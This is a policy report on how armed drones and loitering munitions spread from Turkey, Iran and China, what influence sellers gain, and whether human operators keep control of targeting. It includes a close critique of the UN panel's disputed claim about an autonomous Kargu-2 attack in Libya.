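People in the industry told Crisis Group that Turkish firms may send their own staff to a customer's country for a year or more. Some also claimed that Turkish sellers are more willing than their competitors to share combat experience and to explain the drones' operating systems, so that trained buyers can fly them without help. Customers in turn report how the aircraft behave in unfamiliar heat, humidity or terrain, and the makers use these reports to improve later versions.

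Buyers of Turkish drones still depend on Turkey after delivery. Only Turkish companies make the small guided munitions that fit some of the drones, and Turkey maintains the cameras and frequently updates the software that improves the weapons' accuracy. Crews who have learned one control system also find it easier to move to another model from the same maker. *The "Bayraktar Trap"*, a EurAsian Times opinion piece critical of Turkish exports, reports that Poland's TB2s come with a multi-year contract for training and support, with a NATO agency as the intermediary.

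The study of 275 drone transactions that India's World summarised is the most systematic attempt to find out how far sellers turn this dependence into influence. It builds on an older division of arms exporters into three types. "Hegemonic" exporters sell to gain influence, "industrial" exporters sell for profit, and "restrictive" exporters sell mainly to close allies. The researchers expected a hegemonic exporter to bundle drones with other equipment, tie buyers in with long training and maintenance contracts, and undercut competitors on price. They expected an industrial exporter to focus on joint production and worry less about what the buyer did with the drones.

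Researchers recorded what else each buyer obtained from the same seller within three years of a drone purchase. Turkey followed 83% of its sales with electronic-warfare equipment, such as jammers, and 24% with training agreements. For Israel the figures were 30% and 2%. The two countries agreed to joint production or investment at similar rates, Turkey in 38% of cases and Israel in 36%. The researchers therefore classed Turkey, along with China and to a lesser extent Iran, as hegemonic, Israel as industrial and the United States as restrictive.

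Their case study is Pakistan. In 2018, China offered Pakistan joint production and steep discounts on a large order of armed drones. Pakistan then had to keep buying Chinese missiles for some of its drones, even though the missiles often failed. Dissatisfied, it turned to Turkey, which sold it TB2s and Akincis together with jamming equipment, counter-drone systems and training. Baykar's chief executive promised not to sell to India. The researchers present this as two suppliers competing for influence. It is, but it also shows how limited such influence can be, since Pakistan was supposedly locked in to China and still found another supplier within a few years.

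The study has other limits. A follow-up sale shows that the seller tried to deepen the relationship, not that the buyer changed its policy as a result, and the researchers don't claim otherwise. Countries that are already friendly are likely to trade in both drones and jammers. The researchers tried to allow for this by controlling for earlier defence agreements, but their data on those agreements stop in 2010. They searched news reports for training agreements and must have missed many, because any force new to the TB2 needs instruction from someone. They left out loitering munitions for lack of reliable data, so the figures don't cover the Harpy, the Harop or the Kargu.

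### What Turkey asks of its buyers

A seller with this much influence could insist on careful targeting. Turkish officials told Crisis Group that their contracts forbid attacks on civilians and that several ministries and agencies review each sale. Some Western experts described the policy to Crisis Group as "no questions asked". Eralp (2026), in *Turkey’s Drone Industry at a Strategic Crossroads*, also writes of sales with "no strings attached" and argues that Turkey avoids monitoring how African governments use the drones. He compares the drones with "lethal autonomous systems", which is the wrong term for remotely crewed aircraft.

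The contracts are not public, so outsiders cannot check either account. Coşkun (2022), in *Strengthening Turkish Policy on Drone Exports*, complained that Turkey confirmed its humanitarian conditions only unofficially and under pressure, and urged the government to publish them. He also criticised the foreign minister, Mevlüt Çavuşoğlu, for answering Russian protests about a Ukrainian strike in 2021 by saying that the drones, once sold, "belong to Ukraine". Ukraine does give the orders, but the remark is hard to reconcile with a policy of supervising end use.

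Turkey is known to have acted on such concerns once. A Turkish official told Crisis Group that Turkey briefly suspended exports to Ethiopia after American criticism and reports that Ethiopian forces had used Turkish drones against civilians in the Tigray war. Both governments denied the reports. Turkey also sells to rivals. According to DroneXL (2026), it sold drones to Algeria too when Algeria objected to Morocco's TB2s, and both sides in divided Libya now fly Turkish drones.

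Turkish officials have also described technical controls, including satellite trackers that locate exported drones and a "kill switch" to prevent their use against Turkey. These protect the seller against unauthorised resale and use in wars it does not want. They have little to do with human oversight of an attack, because a tracker cannot show whether the crew of a drone over a village looked for civilians before firing.

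### Factories abroad

The latest deals move production to the buyer's country. Baykar's planned plant in Ukraine was to employ about 500 people and build around 120 drones a year, according to Ukrinform, the Ukrainian news agency. Russian forces have since struck the plant, and Baykar has promised to rebuild it, according to UAS Vision's *Baykar Pledges to Rebuild Destroyed Ukraine Drone Factory*. In February 2025, the company agreed to produce the Akinci and the TB3, a successor to the TB2, in Indonesia. Janes, the defence publisher, reported in May 2026 that the partners had added 12 jet-powered Kızılelma combat drones, for delivery from 2028.

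The most developed project is in Italy, where Baykar bought the aircraft maker Piaggio Aerospace and set up a joint venture with Leonardo, the country's largest defence company. Army Recognition's *Italy’s Leonardo to Co-Produce Türkiye’s Baykar Tactical UAVs and Jet-Powered Combat Drones* describes plans to set up assembly lines for the TB2 and three larger drone types. In February 2026 Leonardo's chief executive expected the first drones by April, according to Daily Sabah's *Baykar-Leonardo UAV partnership nears production milestone* (2026). Göksal sees such ventures as an indirect way for Turkish firms to reach European Union markets and funding in *How Turkish defence companies are bypassing SAFE exclusion* (2026).

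A local plant gives the host country skills and some bargaining power, but the host is less independent than it may seem if the sensors, munitions and software still come from elsewhere. Local assembly could also change who sets the conditions for export, since a TB2 assembled in Italy would presumably need an Italian licence, and Italy might apply stricter scrutiny than Turkey does. Other partnerships reduce the dependence on Turkish munitions. In May 2026 Baykar agreed to fit a guided munition from the United Arab Emirates to the Akinci, according to Daily Sabah's *Baykar inks deal with Italian firm for robotic production line*.

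### The Kargu and its two descriptions

The Kargu, a small loitering munition made by the Turkish company STM, is a much smaller business than the TB2 but matters more for autonomy. Few of its customers are publicly known. Azerbaijan confirmed that it had the weapon in June 2024, when it released a video of an exercise. Binnie's *Kargu loitering munition used in Azerbaijan exercise* describes the video. A soldier launches the munition with a handheld controller, but the video cuts just before a vehicle explodes, so it doesn't show who or what guided the attack. In January 2026 STM announced its first European sale of the Kargu, to a country in both NATO and the EU. Neither STM nor Yaylali's *STM secures first European export of Kargu and Alpagu loitering munitions* names the country.

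STM has given inconsistent totals for the countries that use its drones. Its *KARGU and ALPAGU Head to Europe* (2026) counts 15 countries that use any of the company's small drones. Four months later, STM claimed that the Kargu alone had gone to 15 countries. In May 2025 it had put the number of Kargu users at "more than 10", so the true number is probably between 10 and 15.

The company is just as inconsistent about the operator's role. In the January 2026 announcement, it says the Kargu detects and engages targets "entirely under operator control". In May 2026, STM (2026) described an exercise, watched by military delegations from several countries, in which a single operator launched 20 Kargus that found, classified and attacked targets with live warheads. The company's general manager celebrated "the fully autonomous destruction of targets". A year earlier, STM (2025) had shown six Kargus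 dividing themselves between a mock vehicle and a group of mock soldiers, and said each aircraft could make its own decisions without a central command unit.

Both descriptions could be true. The swarm software may be a separate product that most customers don't have, or the operator may have approved the attack as a whole before the aircraft divided the targets among themselves. STM does not explain which. If one approval covered all 20 aircraft, a person was formally in charge but had no real chance to judge each target.

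Earlier Turkish denials leave the same gap. When a UN panel suggested that Kargus might have attacked people in Libya without human control, STM's chief executive answered that an operator has to press a button, according to EurAsian Times. The head of Turkey's arms procurement agency argued that the Turkish armed forces have a clear procedure for the final order, according to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*. His point is about Turkish soldiers, but a foreign buyer has its own chain of command, and nothing in his answer suggests that the Turkish procedure comes with the weapon.

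### Have buyers copied looser oversight?

If Turkish sales have passed on any practice, it is most likely the way Turkey uses the TB2. According to Péria-Peigné, Turkish forces in northern Syria developed a routine between 2016 and 2019 in which the same drone finds a target and attacks it at once, and they used it more systematically than Western forces did. Company instructors who share combat experience could well teach this routine. Péria-Peigné also suspects that Turkish operators helped Azerbaijan in 2020, because its TB2s had arrived shortly before the war. Striking faster leaves the crew less time to reconsider, but they still select the target. There seems to be no published training material, or comparison of a force before and after it bought the drones, that would show whether buyers adopted the routine.

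There is some evidence of contact between the two armies. Janes reported that Azerbaijan's deputy defence minister visited a Turkish base on the Syrian border, where officers briefed the delegation in an operations room and showed it a Kargu. Visits like this are an obvious way to pass on methods, but what the officers said about approving strikes is not public. STM promises its European customer "full operational alignment" with that country's existing platforms and doctrines. If that is accurate, the weapon is supposed to fit the buyer's rules.

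The evidence critics cite most often is harm to civilians, which can have more than one cause. Turkish Minute (2025) reports that a drone strike on a school in Gedeb, Ethiopia, killed dozens of people during Easter 2025. Ethiopia flies both Turkish and Chinese drones. Experts suggested that the operators were badly trained or had deliberately ignored targeting rules. Wim Zwijnenburg of PAX noted that the drones kept hitting civilians despite having high-definition cameras and night vision. Under either explanation, people chose the target, not a machine. Ignoring the rules would have been an Ethiopian decision, while bad training would mean that the seller gave too little instruction, not that it taught lax methods.

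The available evidence indicates that buyers acquired equipment, training and a lasting need for support. It does not show that they also adopted a looser standard of oversight. This is not strong evidence that they didn't, because such a change would appear mainly in unpublished rules of engagement and training courses.

The makers' claim that an operator stays in charge is most convincing for the TB2, because a remote crew operates it. For the Harop, whether the claim holds depends on which modes the buyer received and how the buyer uses them. IAI does not make the claim for the Harpy, and STM's own publicity has undermined it for the Kargu.

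Outsiders could check the claim in several ways. A list of the modes in each exported version would show what the buyer can switch on. Evaluators could launch a Kargu at a test range, cut its radio link and see whether it attacks a vehicle that nobody has marked. Mission logs that record the times of detection, approval and impact, and the number of aircraft under each operator, would show how much thought the operator could have given each approval. The European Kargu contract may offer the best chance to make these checks, because a government in NATO and the EU is more likely than most of STM's customers to face questions about it in parliament.

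## How did Iranian and Chinese designs spread?

Iran and China have armed many forces that could not have bought similar weapons from the United States. Iran supplied expendable drones to allied armed groups, sold them to Russia, and then helped Russia manufacture them. China mostly sold finished armed drones to governments, especially in the Middle East and Africa.

### An Israeli airframe without its seeker

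The Shahed-136, Iran's best-known drone, is based on the Israeli Harpy. *Uninhabited Middle East* (2026), a study by the London think tank IISS, traces the drone to Shahed Aviation Industries, which used to refurbish light helicopters. In the late 2000s the company reverse-engineered an Israeli surveillance drone that had crash-landed in Iran. In the mid-2010s it copied the Harpy, added satellite navigation and named the result the Shahed-131. It then enlarged the design and fitted a more powerful engine to make the Shahed-136.

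Iran copied the Harpy's airframe but, at least in the version Russia received in 2022, left out the radar seeker that makes the Harpy an autonomous weapon. A design without the seeker suits a country that wants to threaten refineries, ports and power stations, because these targets are fixed and mostly emit no radar signal.

China's copy of the Harpy, the ASN-301, kept a radar seeker but has no confirmed exports. Iran's copy, the Shahed-136, cannot choose a target, but it has spread much further because it offers long range at a low price. *Analysis Of Shahed Drones From Ukraine To The Middle East*, an article in The Defence Horizon Journal, gives it a range of 2,000 km, a warhead of 40 to 50 kg and a production cost of $20,000 to $50,000. The cost is uncertain because the article takes it from a consumer pricing website.

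### Supply to allied armed groups

In 2016, the Houthis began attacking the Saudi-led coalition in Yemen with one-way drones derived from Iran's Ababil-T, according to IISS. They later used longer-range Sammad drones, also an Iranian design, to reach deep into Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

The Houthis may not have carried out the most famous attack they claimed, the September 2019 strike on Saudi oil facilities at Abqaiq and Khurais with Shahed-131 drones and cruise missiles. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* credits the Houthis with the first use of Shahed-type drones that year. IISS is more cautious, because some reports placed the launch site in Iraq or Iran. The attack is therefore weak evidence of what the Houthis could do at the time. It does show why a government might want armed allies with the same drones as its own, since their claims of responsibility make it harder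 to establish who attacked.

Houthi production also shows that a recipient's industry affects which designs it can make. IISS notes that Russia mastered the fairly complex Shahed-136, while the Houthis produced only simpler designs such as the Sammad. The Houthis reportedly build the structural parts themselves and buy mostly Chinese commercial components through their own networks. This fits Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, if we add that a supplier can offer a simpler weapon to a less capable customer.

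The Houthis later used drones to attack merchant ships in the Red Sea and the Gulf of Aden. IISS considers this the most successful drone campaign by any member of Iran's alliance after October 2023. Some of the drones, such as the Shihab, could loiter. A moving ship is harder to hit than a refinery because its position at launch soon goes out of date. IISS does not explain who or what selected the ship in the last stage of an attack, so the campaign is not evidence of autonomous targeting.

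Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, needed less range because it could reach northern Israel from southern Lebanon. Its small drones could fly low through hilly country, and some were electric models that gave off little heat or noise. On 13 October 2024 one of its drones struck an army barracks near Binyamina, killing four soldiers and injuring 58. Iran also supplied groups in Iraq. Drone attacks by Iranian-backed groups injured two dozen American soldiers in October 2023, according to RUSI's *A Decade-Long Struggle to Thwart Iran’s Drones Carries Warnings for the UK*.

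### Russia buys the drone, then the factory

Russia is the only government that IISS names as a buyer of Iranian one-way attack drones. Iran has tried to sell weapons abroad, and *Drones in Israel–US–Iran War*, from the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA, dates the export centre of Iran's defence ministry to 1989. Leaked marketing material that Iran presented to Russia included versions of the Shahed-136 that could loiter and work with airborne radio relays.

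The first shipment of Shaheds reached Russia in mid-August 2022, according to CSIS. On 13 September, Ukrainian forces recovered the wreckage of one near Kupiansk, marked with its Russian name, Geran-2. About two months later, a Russian delegation travelled to Iran to complete a $1.75 billion deal to produce the drone at Alabuga, an industrial zone in Tatarstan. Alabuga contracted to supply the Russian military with 6,000 drones. Dividing the whole payment by that number gives about $290,000 per drone, many times the usual estimate of what a Shahed costs to make. Russia was presumably also paying for know-how and equipment, and Iran had little competition.

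Iran first sent Russia complete aircraft, then components for assembly, while Russian workers learned to make the airframe and eventually most of the parts. By July 2023, Iran had reportedly delivered 600 complete Shahed-136s and Russia's Alabuga factory had assembled another 300, according to CSIS's *A Closer Look at the Yelabuga UAV Factory* (2026). Press reports of SIPRI figures put Russia's total at about 6,700 Iranian drones by the end of 2025, so that total probably includes many that Russia assembled itself.

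Another plant, run by the state-owned company Kupol in Izhevsk, started making its own version in 2023. According to CSIS, Kupol replaced the Iranian engine with Chinese copies of the same German model, and the Iranian satellite receiver and flight controller with Russian ones. Kupol made 2,000 drones in 2024 and planned to make more than 6,000 in 2025, according to company documents that Reuters reviewed and Defence Blog cites in *Russia ramps up kamikaze drone production with Chinese help*.

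Alabuga grew much faster than planned. Iran Watch's *Alabuga Drone Plant* cites an estimate that it had supplied around 4,500 drones by April 2024, though its contract gave it until September 2025 to supply 6,000. By early 2026 it was reportedly producing more than 5,500 a month, nearly as many as the entire original order. CSIS's satellite images show two unfinished buildings in 2021 and a complex of up to 116 buildings by early 2026, but CSIS acknowledges that images cannot confirm how many drones the plant produces.

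Launch figures are a reason for some caution about the monthly total. *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) counted 5,131 Shahed-type drones launched that month, of which 3,065 were strike drones and the rest decoys. The reported output may therefore include decoys, or Russia may have been building up a stock. Production has since shifted to the faster, jet-powered Geran-4 and Geran-5. *Russia builds 3,000 jet-powered Geran-4 drones a month to outrun Ukraine's interceptors* (Aris, 2026) cites Ukrainian military intelligence as putting their combined output at around 3,000 a month.

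Building so many drones takes a large workforce. Media reports in November 2025 said that North Korea was supplying 12,000 workers for the zone, and CSIS counted new housing there for about 20,000 people. CSIS says in its summary that the North Koreans supported the rapid growth, but says in its main text that the nature and extent of their role are unknown. Some may work in construction or in other factories. CSIS thinks it somewhat more likely than not that North Korean designers and engineers have at least visited the plant to study how it designs and builds drones, and they could take that knowledge home. The plant also recruits elsewhere, and Kyiv Post's *Russia Expands Alabuga Drone Factory by 340 Hectares* reports that many recruits expected jobs in construction or hospitality but ended up on drone assembly lines.

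Once Russia could make the drones itself, Iran lost much of its bargaining power. NDTV's *Russia Builds Shahed-136 Drones Independently, Tensions With Iran Rise* relays a CNN report in which a Western intelligence official called the partnership "purely transactional". Russia had done little to help Iran when Israel bombed it in June 2025. Russia may since have begun to help Iran. Kyiv Post reports that Russia has started sending drones back to Iran, and The New Arab cites Western intelligence reports that Moscow has advised Tehran on how to use them. These claims come largely from Russia's opponents, but Iran would have reason to learn from Russia, which has launched far more Shaheds than anyone else.

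### Russia puts an operator back in the attack

Russia's early copies, like the original, transmitted no data, so their crews could not tell whether the drones had arrived. According to CSIS, this changed gradually. After the 4G modem of November 2023, engineers tried a modem with a camera, and by June 2025 almost all Gerans carried a standard unit that transmitted flight data. That summer Russia began fitting Chinese mesh radios, which let each drone relay signals for others nearby. An operator in Russia could then watch live video from a drone deep inside Ukraine and redirect the drone to a different target.

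CSIS concludes that the Geran had become a remotely piloted strike aircraft that could loiter. This improved human oversight compared with the 2022 version, because a person could now see the target shortly before the strike. That person could also look for new targets, so better oversight did not necessarily mean less harm. The link works only if enough drones are in the air to form a chain. IISS's *UAVs* (2026) is more tentative about the network, saying that the modems "could" turn the drones into repeaters.

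Russia has also added image recognition to some of its drones, which raises the question of whether they can select targets themselves. But most of the documented changes to the Geran help it get past Ukrainian defences. Its satellite antennas grew from four elements to 16 to resist jamming, and the Geran-4 can reach about 500 km/h. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung (2026), a German political foundation, reports that Ukraine's interception rate fell from 90.1% in June to 86.8% in July 2026, mainly because Russia was using more of the faster models. The drop meant 160 more hits on infrastructure.

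### The American copy

The United States has copied the Shahed too. Its Low-Cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System (LUCAS) grew out of the FLM-136, which the American company SpektreWorks reverse-engineered from the Iranian drone, according to Shephard Media's *March Drone Digest* (2026). *Analysis Of Shahed Drones* puts the price of LUCAS at $35,000 to $40,000. A German radar-hunting drone had earlier led to the Israeli Harpy, which led to the Shahed. Among these designs, only Russia's version of the Shahed is known to have been made with the original maker's help.

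LUCAS can communicate with satellites and command centres and can carry surveillance sensors instead of a warhead, according to *Analysis Of Shahed Drones From Ukraine To The Middle East*. Such a communications link could let an operator change the target during flight. The article does not specify who chooses the target in practice, and a connected drone is not necessarily an autonomous weapon.

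### The Iran war of 2026

The United States and Israel began an air war against Iran on 28 February 2026. *Clear Warning*, a guest commentary by James Page for the London defence institute RUSI, calls it the first major war between states in which both sides used drones and loitering munitions from the start. Page counts the Shahed-136 as a loitering munition, although the standard model does not wait for a target. The United States used its LUCAS drone in combat for the first time, through Task Force Scorpion. Much more is known about the Iranian side, because the Gulf states published daily counts of what Iran fired at them.

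Iran's earlier drone attacks on Israel had achieved little. In April 2024 it launched about 170 one-way attack drones along with missiles, and Israel said that none of the drones entered its airspace. In June 2025 it launched about 1,000, and Israeli officials told IISS that only one or two hit Israel. The drones were so slow that Iran had to launch them hours before its ballistic missiles, which gave the defenders ample warning.

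In 2026 Iran also attacked closer targets in the Gulf states. According to Tel Aviv University's Elrom Center, about half of these strikes targeted the UAE, and more than 80% of the weapons fired at the UAE were drones.

| Up to | Drones detected | Intercepted | Fell in the UAE | Share intercepted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | 812 | 755 | 57 | 93% | Reuters (2026) |
| About 10 March | 1,475 | 1,385 | 90 | 94% | Aletihad |
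| 8 April | Not given | 2,256 | Not given | Unknown | The National's *Live updates* (2026) |

The UAE stopped 94% of the drones, which is a very good rate, but 90 still came down in the country in less than two weeks. Some may have hit nothing important. The figures also come from a government at war that had reason to reassure residents and investors. Still, they suggest that drones were more effective against the UAE than against Israel in 2025, probably because the UAE is much closer to Iran and had less time to react.

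An attack on an operations centre in Kuwait on 1 March, very likely by a Shahed-136, caused the largest single loss of American service members in the war up to that point, according to RUSI. On 5 March Iranian Arash-2 drones hit the airport of Nakhchivan in Azerbaijan. On 27 March drones and at least one missile destroyed an American E-3 radar aircraft worth about $280 million. The two sides announced a conditional ceasefire on 8 April, but RUSI records Iranian drone salvoes until 22 April and strikes on the UAE on 4 and 10 May.

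Page estimates, based mainly on the UAE, that defenders spent about 28 times as much on interceptors as Iran spent on the Shaheds they shot down. If a Shahed costs $35,000, that is nearly $1 million per interception. A Patriot missile costs roughly $4 million, so the defenders must also have used cheaper means. In *Analysis Of Shahed Drones*, the head of an American drone company puts the ratio at only ten to one. Neither ratio includes the value of what an interceptor protects, and a refinery or a crowded hotel may be worth far more than the missile. The ratio could also fall quickly, because Ukraine makes interceptor drones for about $1,000 each and the Gulf states have shown great interest in them.

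Reusable drones fared badly by comparison. The United States had reportedly lost 24 MQ-9 Reapers by 10 April. Crisis Group estimated that a Reaper costs $20 million, so the lost aircraft cost as much as 12,000 LUCAS drones. Such losses give other armed forces a reason to buy expendable aircraft even if they have no interest in autonomy.

People seem to have chosen the targets in this war, at least in the attacks that RUSI describes. Before a strike on a US base in Baghdad on 24 March, an Iranian-backed group scouted the target with a small quadcopter, and Page suspects that Iran did the same in Kuwait. An operator watched the quadcopter's video and other drones then attacked the place it had found, so the attack drones needed no camera or recognition software.

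### Chinese armed drones

China mainly exports reusable armed drones of the CH and Wing Loong series, both made by state-owned companies. Madhavan's *The Sky's the Limit* lists 18 buyers, based on SIPRI data. The largest known orders came from Pakistan (103 aircraft), Saudi Arabia (85), the UAE (50) and Egypt (42), together about two-thirds of the total. Of these four, only Pakistan buys most kinds of weapons from China on a large scale. This suggests the Arab buyers wanted something their usual Western suppliers would not sell them.

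The UAE is the standard example of a country said to have bought Chinese drones because of American restrictions. In 2013 it ordered Predator drones that the United States had modified so that they could not carry weapons. Madhavan writes that it turned to the Chinese Wing Loong in response, but IISS dates the first Emirati purchase of Wing Loongs to around 2010. Both accounts may be partly right, since the Gulf states had been asking the United States for such drones for years and the date of the Chinese deal is approximate. American restrictions probably helped China win customers, though the UAE may have turned to China before it ordered the unarmed Predators.

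Demand from Africa and the Middle East also gave Chinese companies a reason to sell drones. *Wings Along the BRI*, from LSE IDEAS, a foreign-policy centre at the London School of Economics, argues that this demand strengthens China's drone industry and brings the government political benefits. Those benefits may not last, because Saudi Arabia and the UAE were dissatisfied with their Chinese drones, according to IISS, and have since ordered Turkish ones. In May 2025 Qatar agreed to buy eight armed American MQ-9Bs for almost $2 billion.

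Some of the older Chinese aircraft may have stayed in use. IISS thinks that Gulf states have moved some of them to the wars in Libya and Sudan, and that the UAE provided Chinese drones to Ethiopia's government and to the Rapid Support Forces, a Sudanese paramilitary group. SIPRI's data on Chinese exports include Ethiopia but give no quantity. It is unclear whether the UAE handed the drones over or operated them itself. Either way, a sale to one government can bring armed drones into several other wars, and the original seller may have little control over this.

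The Wing Loong connects to its ground station by satellite, so a remote crew can operate it from much further away than the 150 km possible with the TB2. These sales let more governments carry out air strikes without risking a pilot, though people still selected the targets.

### Chinese expendable drones and the Blowfish

China also makes expendable drones, but there is much less evidence that it exports them. CSIS describes the Feilong-300D, which China unveiled at an air show in 2024, as a copy of the Shahed. T2COM (2025), a US Army command, discusses truck-launched one-way drones as part of China's own preparations for a war over Taiwan. One possible export is the Sunflower 200, which looks like the Shahed-136. IISS lists a purchase of an unknown number by the United Arab Emirates around 2023, but classes the aircraft as a light armed surveillance drone. China has influenced this type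 of weapon more clearly by supplying engines and electronics for Russia's drones.

In November 2019 the US defence secretary, Mark Esper, told a conference on artificial intelligence that Chinese manufacturers were selling drones advertised as fully autonomous, including in lethal strikes. Press coverage linked his claim to the Blowfish A3, a small armed helicopter drone made by the Chinese company Ziyan, which had advertised it as able to carry out reconnaissance and precision strikes autonomously. Press reports that year named the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Pakistan as customers or possible customers for the Blowfish series.

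Esper's remark was about advertising, but people often repeat it as if China had delivered autonomous weapons. As with the Kargu, it is unclear from the advertising whether the machine finds its own target or attacks one that a person has chosen. Even a confirmed delivery would not show which kind the buyer had received.

The usual sources are not much help in checking whether China delivered any Blowfish helicopters. IISS's table of Gulf purchases from 2010 to 2025 omits the Blowfish, but it is only a selection. Madhavan covers only fixed-wing aircraft, and SIPRI's 150 kg minimum excludes a helicopter this small, so a sale could have gone unrecorded. A contract with a technical annex, wreckage with intact software, or an operator's account would be much better evidence than a brochure or a gap in a database. Without any of these, the Blowfish is an example of a company marketing autonomy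 abroad, and it remains unproven that a foreign force has used it to select targets.

### Range first, target selection later

Iran and China have mostly spread the ability to strike distant targets cheaply and, in Iran's case, in large numbers. Where drones of Iranian origin can now find targets, their users seem to have added that ability later, under the pressure of war. Russia bought a weapon that could hit only fixed coordinates, then spent years adding communication links, cameras and, in some cases, image recognition. An exporter or government that checked the drones only as they left the factory in 2022 would have missed these additions.

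Such additions can also reach the original supplier. In June 2025 Ukrainian intelligence reported an Iranian-made Shahed with a camera and an Nvidia computer for onboard image processing, and IISS thinks it was probably tested in combat in Ukraine. If Iran adopts this equipment widely, the Houthis and other allied groups could receive it without developing anything themselves. The computer does not prove that the drone chose its own targets, because the same hardware could guide it to a place that a person had selected. Iran also appears to be working on this kind of navigation, which compares the ground below with stored images.

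## Did a drone attack people on its own in Libya?

Nobody appears to have shown that a drone attacked people on its own in Libya, although Libya is the usual example of a machine attacking people without an operator. In spring 2020, forces of the UN-recognised Government of National Accord (GNA) broke out of Tripoli with Turkish help and drove back the army of Khalifa Haftar, a general who had been trying to take the capital since April 2019. The GNA forces' weapons included the Kargu-2, the small Turkish quadcopter that its maker has advertised both as operator-controlled and as autonomous. A year later, UN investigators wrote two sentences that led news outlets around the world to report that a Kargu-2 had hunted people by itself, which the investigators had not shown.

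### From stalemate to breakout

Both sides had drones from early in the fight for Tripoli. Lee reports in *Chinese-made missiles and drones used in Libya conflict, UN experts find* that UN experts examined photographs of debris from missile strikes in April 2019 and identified a Chinese-made Blue Arrow missile, which they suspected a Wing Loong II drone had fired. Haftar's spokesman accused the GNA of using Turkish drones, though Janes noted that he offered no evidence.

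By the end of 2019 Haftar had the advantage in the air. The UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021) attributes this to his jets, attack helicopters and Wing Loong II drones. The GNA had Turkish TB2 drones, but Haftar's forces could hit them on the ground at the Tripoli and Misrata airports or shoot them down with Pantsir air-defence systems supplied by the United Arab Emirates.

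Turkey had already supplied a jamming system when it signed a military agreement with the GNA in November 2019. It then sent frigates, air-defence missiles, anti-aircraft guns and military advisers, despite a UN arms embargo. Haftar's aircraft could no longer operate freely. On 27 March 2020 the GNA's prime minister announced an offensive called Peace Storm. GNA forces retook the western coast in April and pushed Haftar's troops away from Tripoli by early June.

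### What the UN panel wrote

The panel, six independent experts who monitored the embargo, published its 548-page report (S/2021/229) in March 2021. Its famous paragraph 63 describes how foreign weapons changed the fighting. The panel wrote that after the breakout, armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems" such as the Kargu-2 "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops. It added that the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity", which gave them a "fire, forget and find" capability.

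The panel did not say that any particular strike happened without an operator. A weapon that does not require a radio link may still have one, and "programmed" could refer to the maker's design or to settings the crew chose. A munition also needs no link to fly to coordinates or follow a vehicle that an operator has already marked. The word "find" suggests a weapon that searches for targets on its own, but the panel did not explain what it searched for or how.

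The "or" does not make clear which kind of aircraft made which attack. In the next paragraph the panel wrote that both kinds harassed the retreating units, so it evidently believed that the Kargu-2 or similar munitions took part. It did not say that they killed anyone. Paragraph 64 mentions "significant casualties", but these were losses of Pantsirs, which the panel wrote occurred even when the systems were in a "passive electro-optical role", meaning that their crews were aiming with cameras instead of radar. James Vincent of The Verge took the casualties to be Haftar's soldiers in an article that Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reprints as part of a teaching case for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC).

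The panel also gave no date for the attacks. It placed them after the offensive began in March 2020, when troops were retreating, though press accounts usually date them to March itself. Its table of embargo violations lists 27 May, when the campaign around Tripoli was nearly over, as the date the panel identified the Kargu-2. The weapon may have arrived earlier, because the table doesn't record delivery dates.

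Paragraph 63 refers to annex 30, a one-page infographic on the Kargu-2. The panel offered such annexes as evidence of embargo violations. To establish a violation, it had to show that a weapon had reached Libya, but not how anyone had used it. Both the annex and the table call the Kargu-2 a "loitering munition". For its account of the fighting, the panel listed confidential military sources, reports from the UN mission in Libya, two published analyses, its own continuing analysis and social media commentary. It listed them all in one footnote for the whole account, so readers cannot tell which source, if any, described how crews had programmed the Kargu-2.

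The panel was more precise about other attacks. It dated an air strike on a military academy in Tripoli, reported 30 dead and concluded that the attack had "almost certainly" violated humanitarian law. For explosions that killed 17 civilians in Qasr Bin Ghashir, it acknowledged that its images were too coarse to identify the weapon. The Kargu-2 passage has no date, location or number of victims, and the panel did not indicate how confident it was.

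The table also lists an Israeli Harpy, which the panel identified on 6 April 2020 among the weapons sent to the GNA's side. The panel did not name a country responsible. The Harpy would be a more plausible candidate for an autonomous attack than the Kargu-2, since its basic mode has no operator and it attacks air-defence radars, such as the Pantsir's. But paragraphs 63 and 64 do not mention it by name, and in such an attack it would have selected a radar as its target rather than a person.

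### How the press turned it into a killing

Few people noticed the passage until late May 2021, when New Scientist reported on it, according to Newshub's *Drones that kill without human input already used in conflicts* (2021). At about the same time, the analyst Zachary Kallenborn wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the incident would probably be a historic first "if anyone was killed in an autonomous attack".

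Other accounts were less careful. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) opened by stating that a drone able to pick its own targets had attacked soldiers, and added "if confirmed" only in the next sentence. Gizmodo said the drone had acted "without its handlers' say-so", though it acknowledged that casualties were unclear. Military Africa (2021) reported without qualification that a Kargu-2 had "hunted down and killed one of Haftar's soldiers", but the UN passage mentions no such soldier.

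These accounts treated the drone's ability to attack on its own as proof that it had done so, and some then treated an attack as proof that someone had died. They also turned a general description of several weeks of fighting into a single incident. Some large news organisations kept the uncertainty. The New York Times used "may have" in its headline, which News Sniffer preserves in *A.I. Drone May Have Acted on Its Own in Attacking Fighters* (2021). NPR explained in *A Military Drone With A Mind Of Its Own*, carried by its member station WRVO, that the panel had not explicitly reported a killing.

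The error persisted after the first week of coverage. An otherwise cautious 2022 commentary from Utrecht University asks whether the Kargu-2 or other loitering munitions were responsible for "the death of the combatants", as if the panel had established that one of these weapons had killed people.

### Denials and doubts

Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* reported that STM, the Kargu's maker, denied the weapon had attacked targets autonomously in Libya. But according to The Standard's *Robot wars may have started*, the company had described the Kargu as able to select targets autonomously in a "fire and forget" mode. The denial could still be true, because a crew may never have switched that mode on, but STM had a strong reason to play down the weapon's autonomy once the report was out.

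The United Nations declined to comment to the New York Times on the report, which independent experts had written. None of the six experts seems to have publicly explained the passage since.

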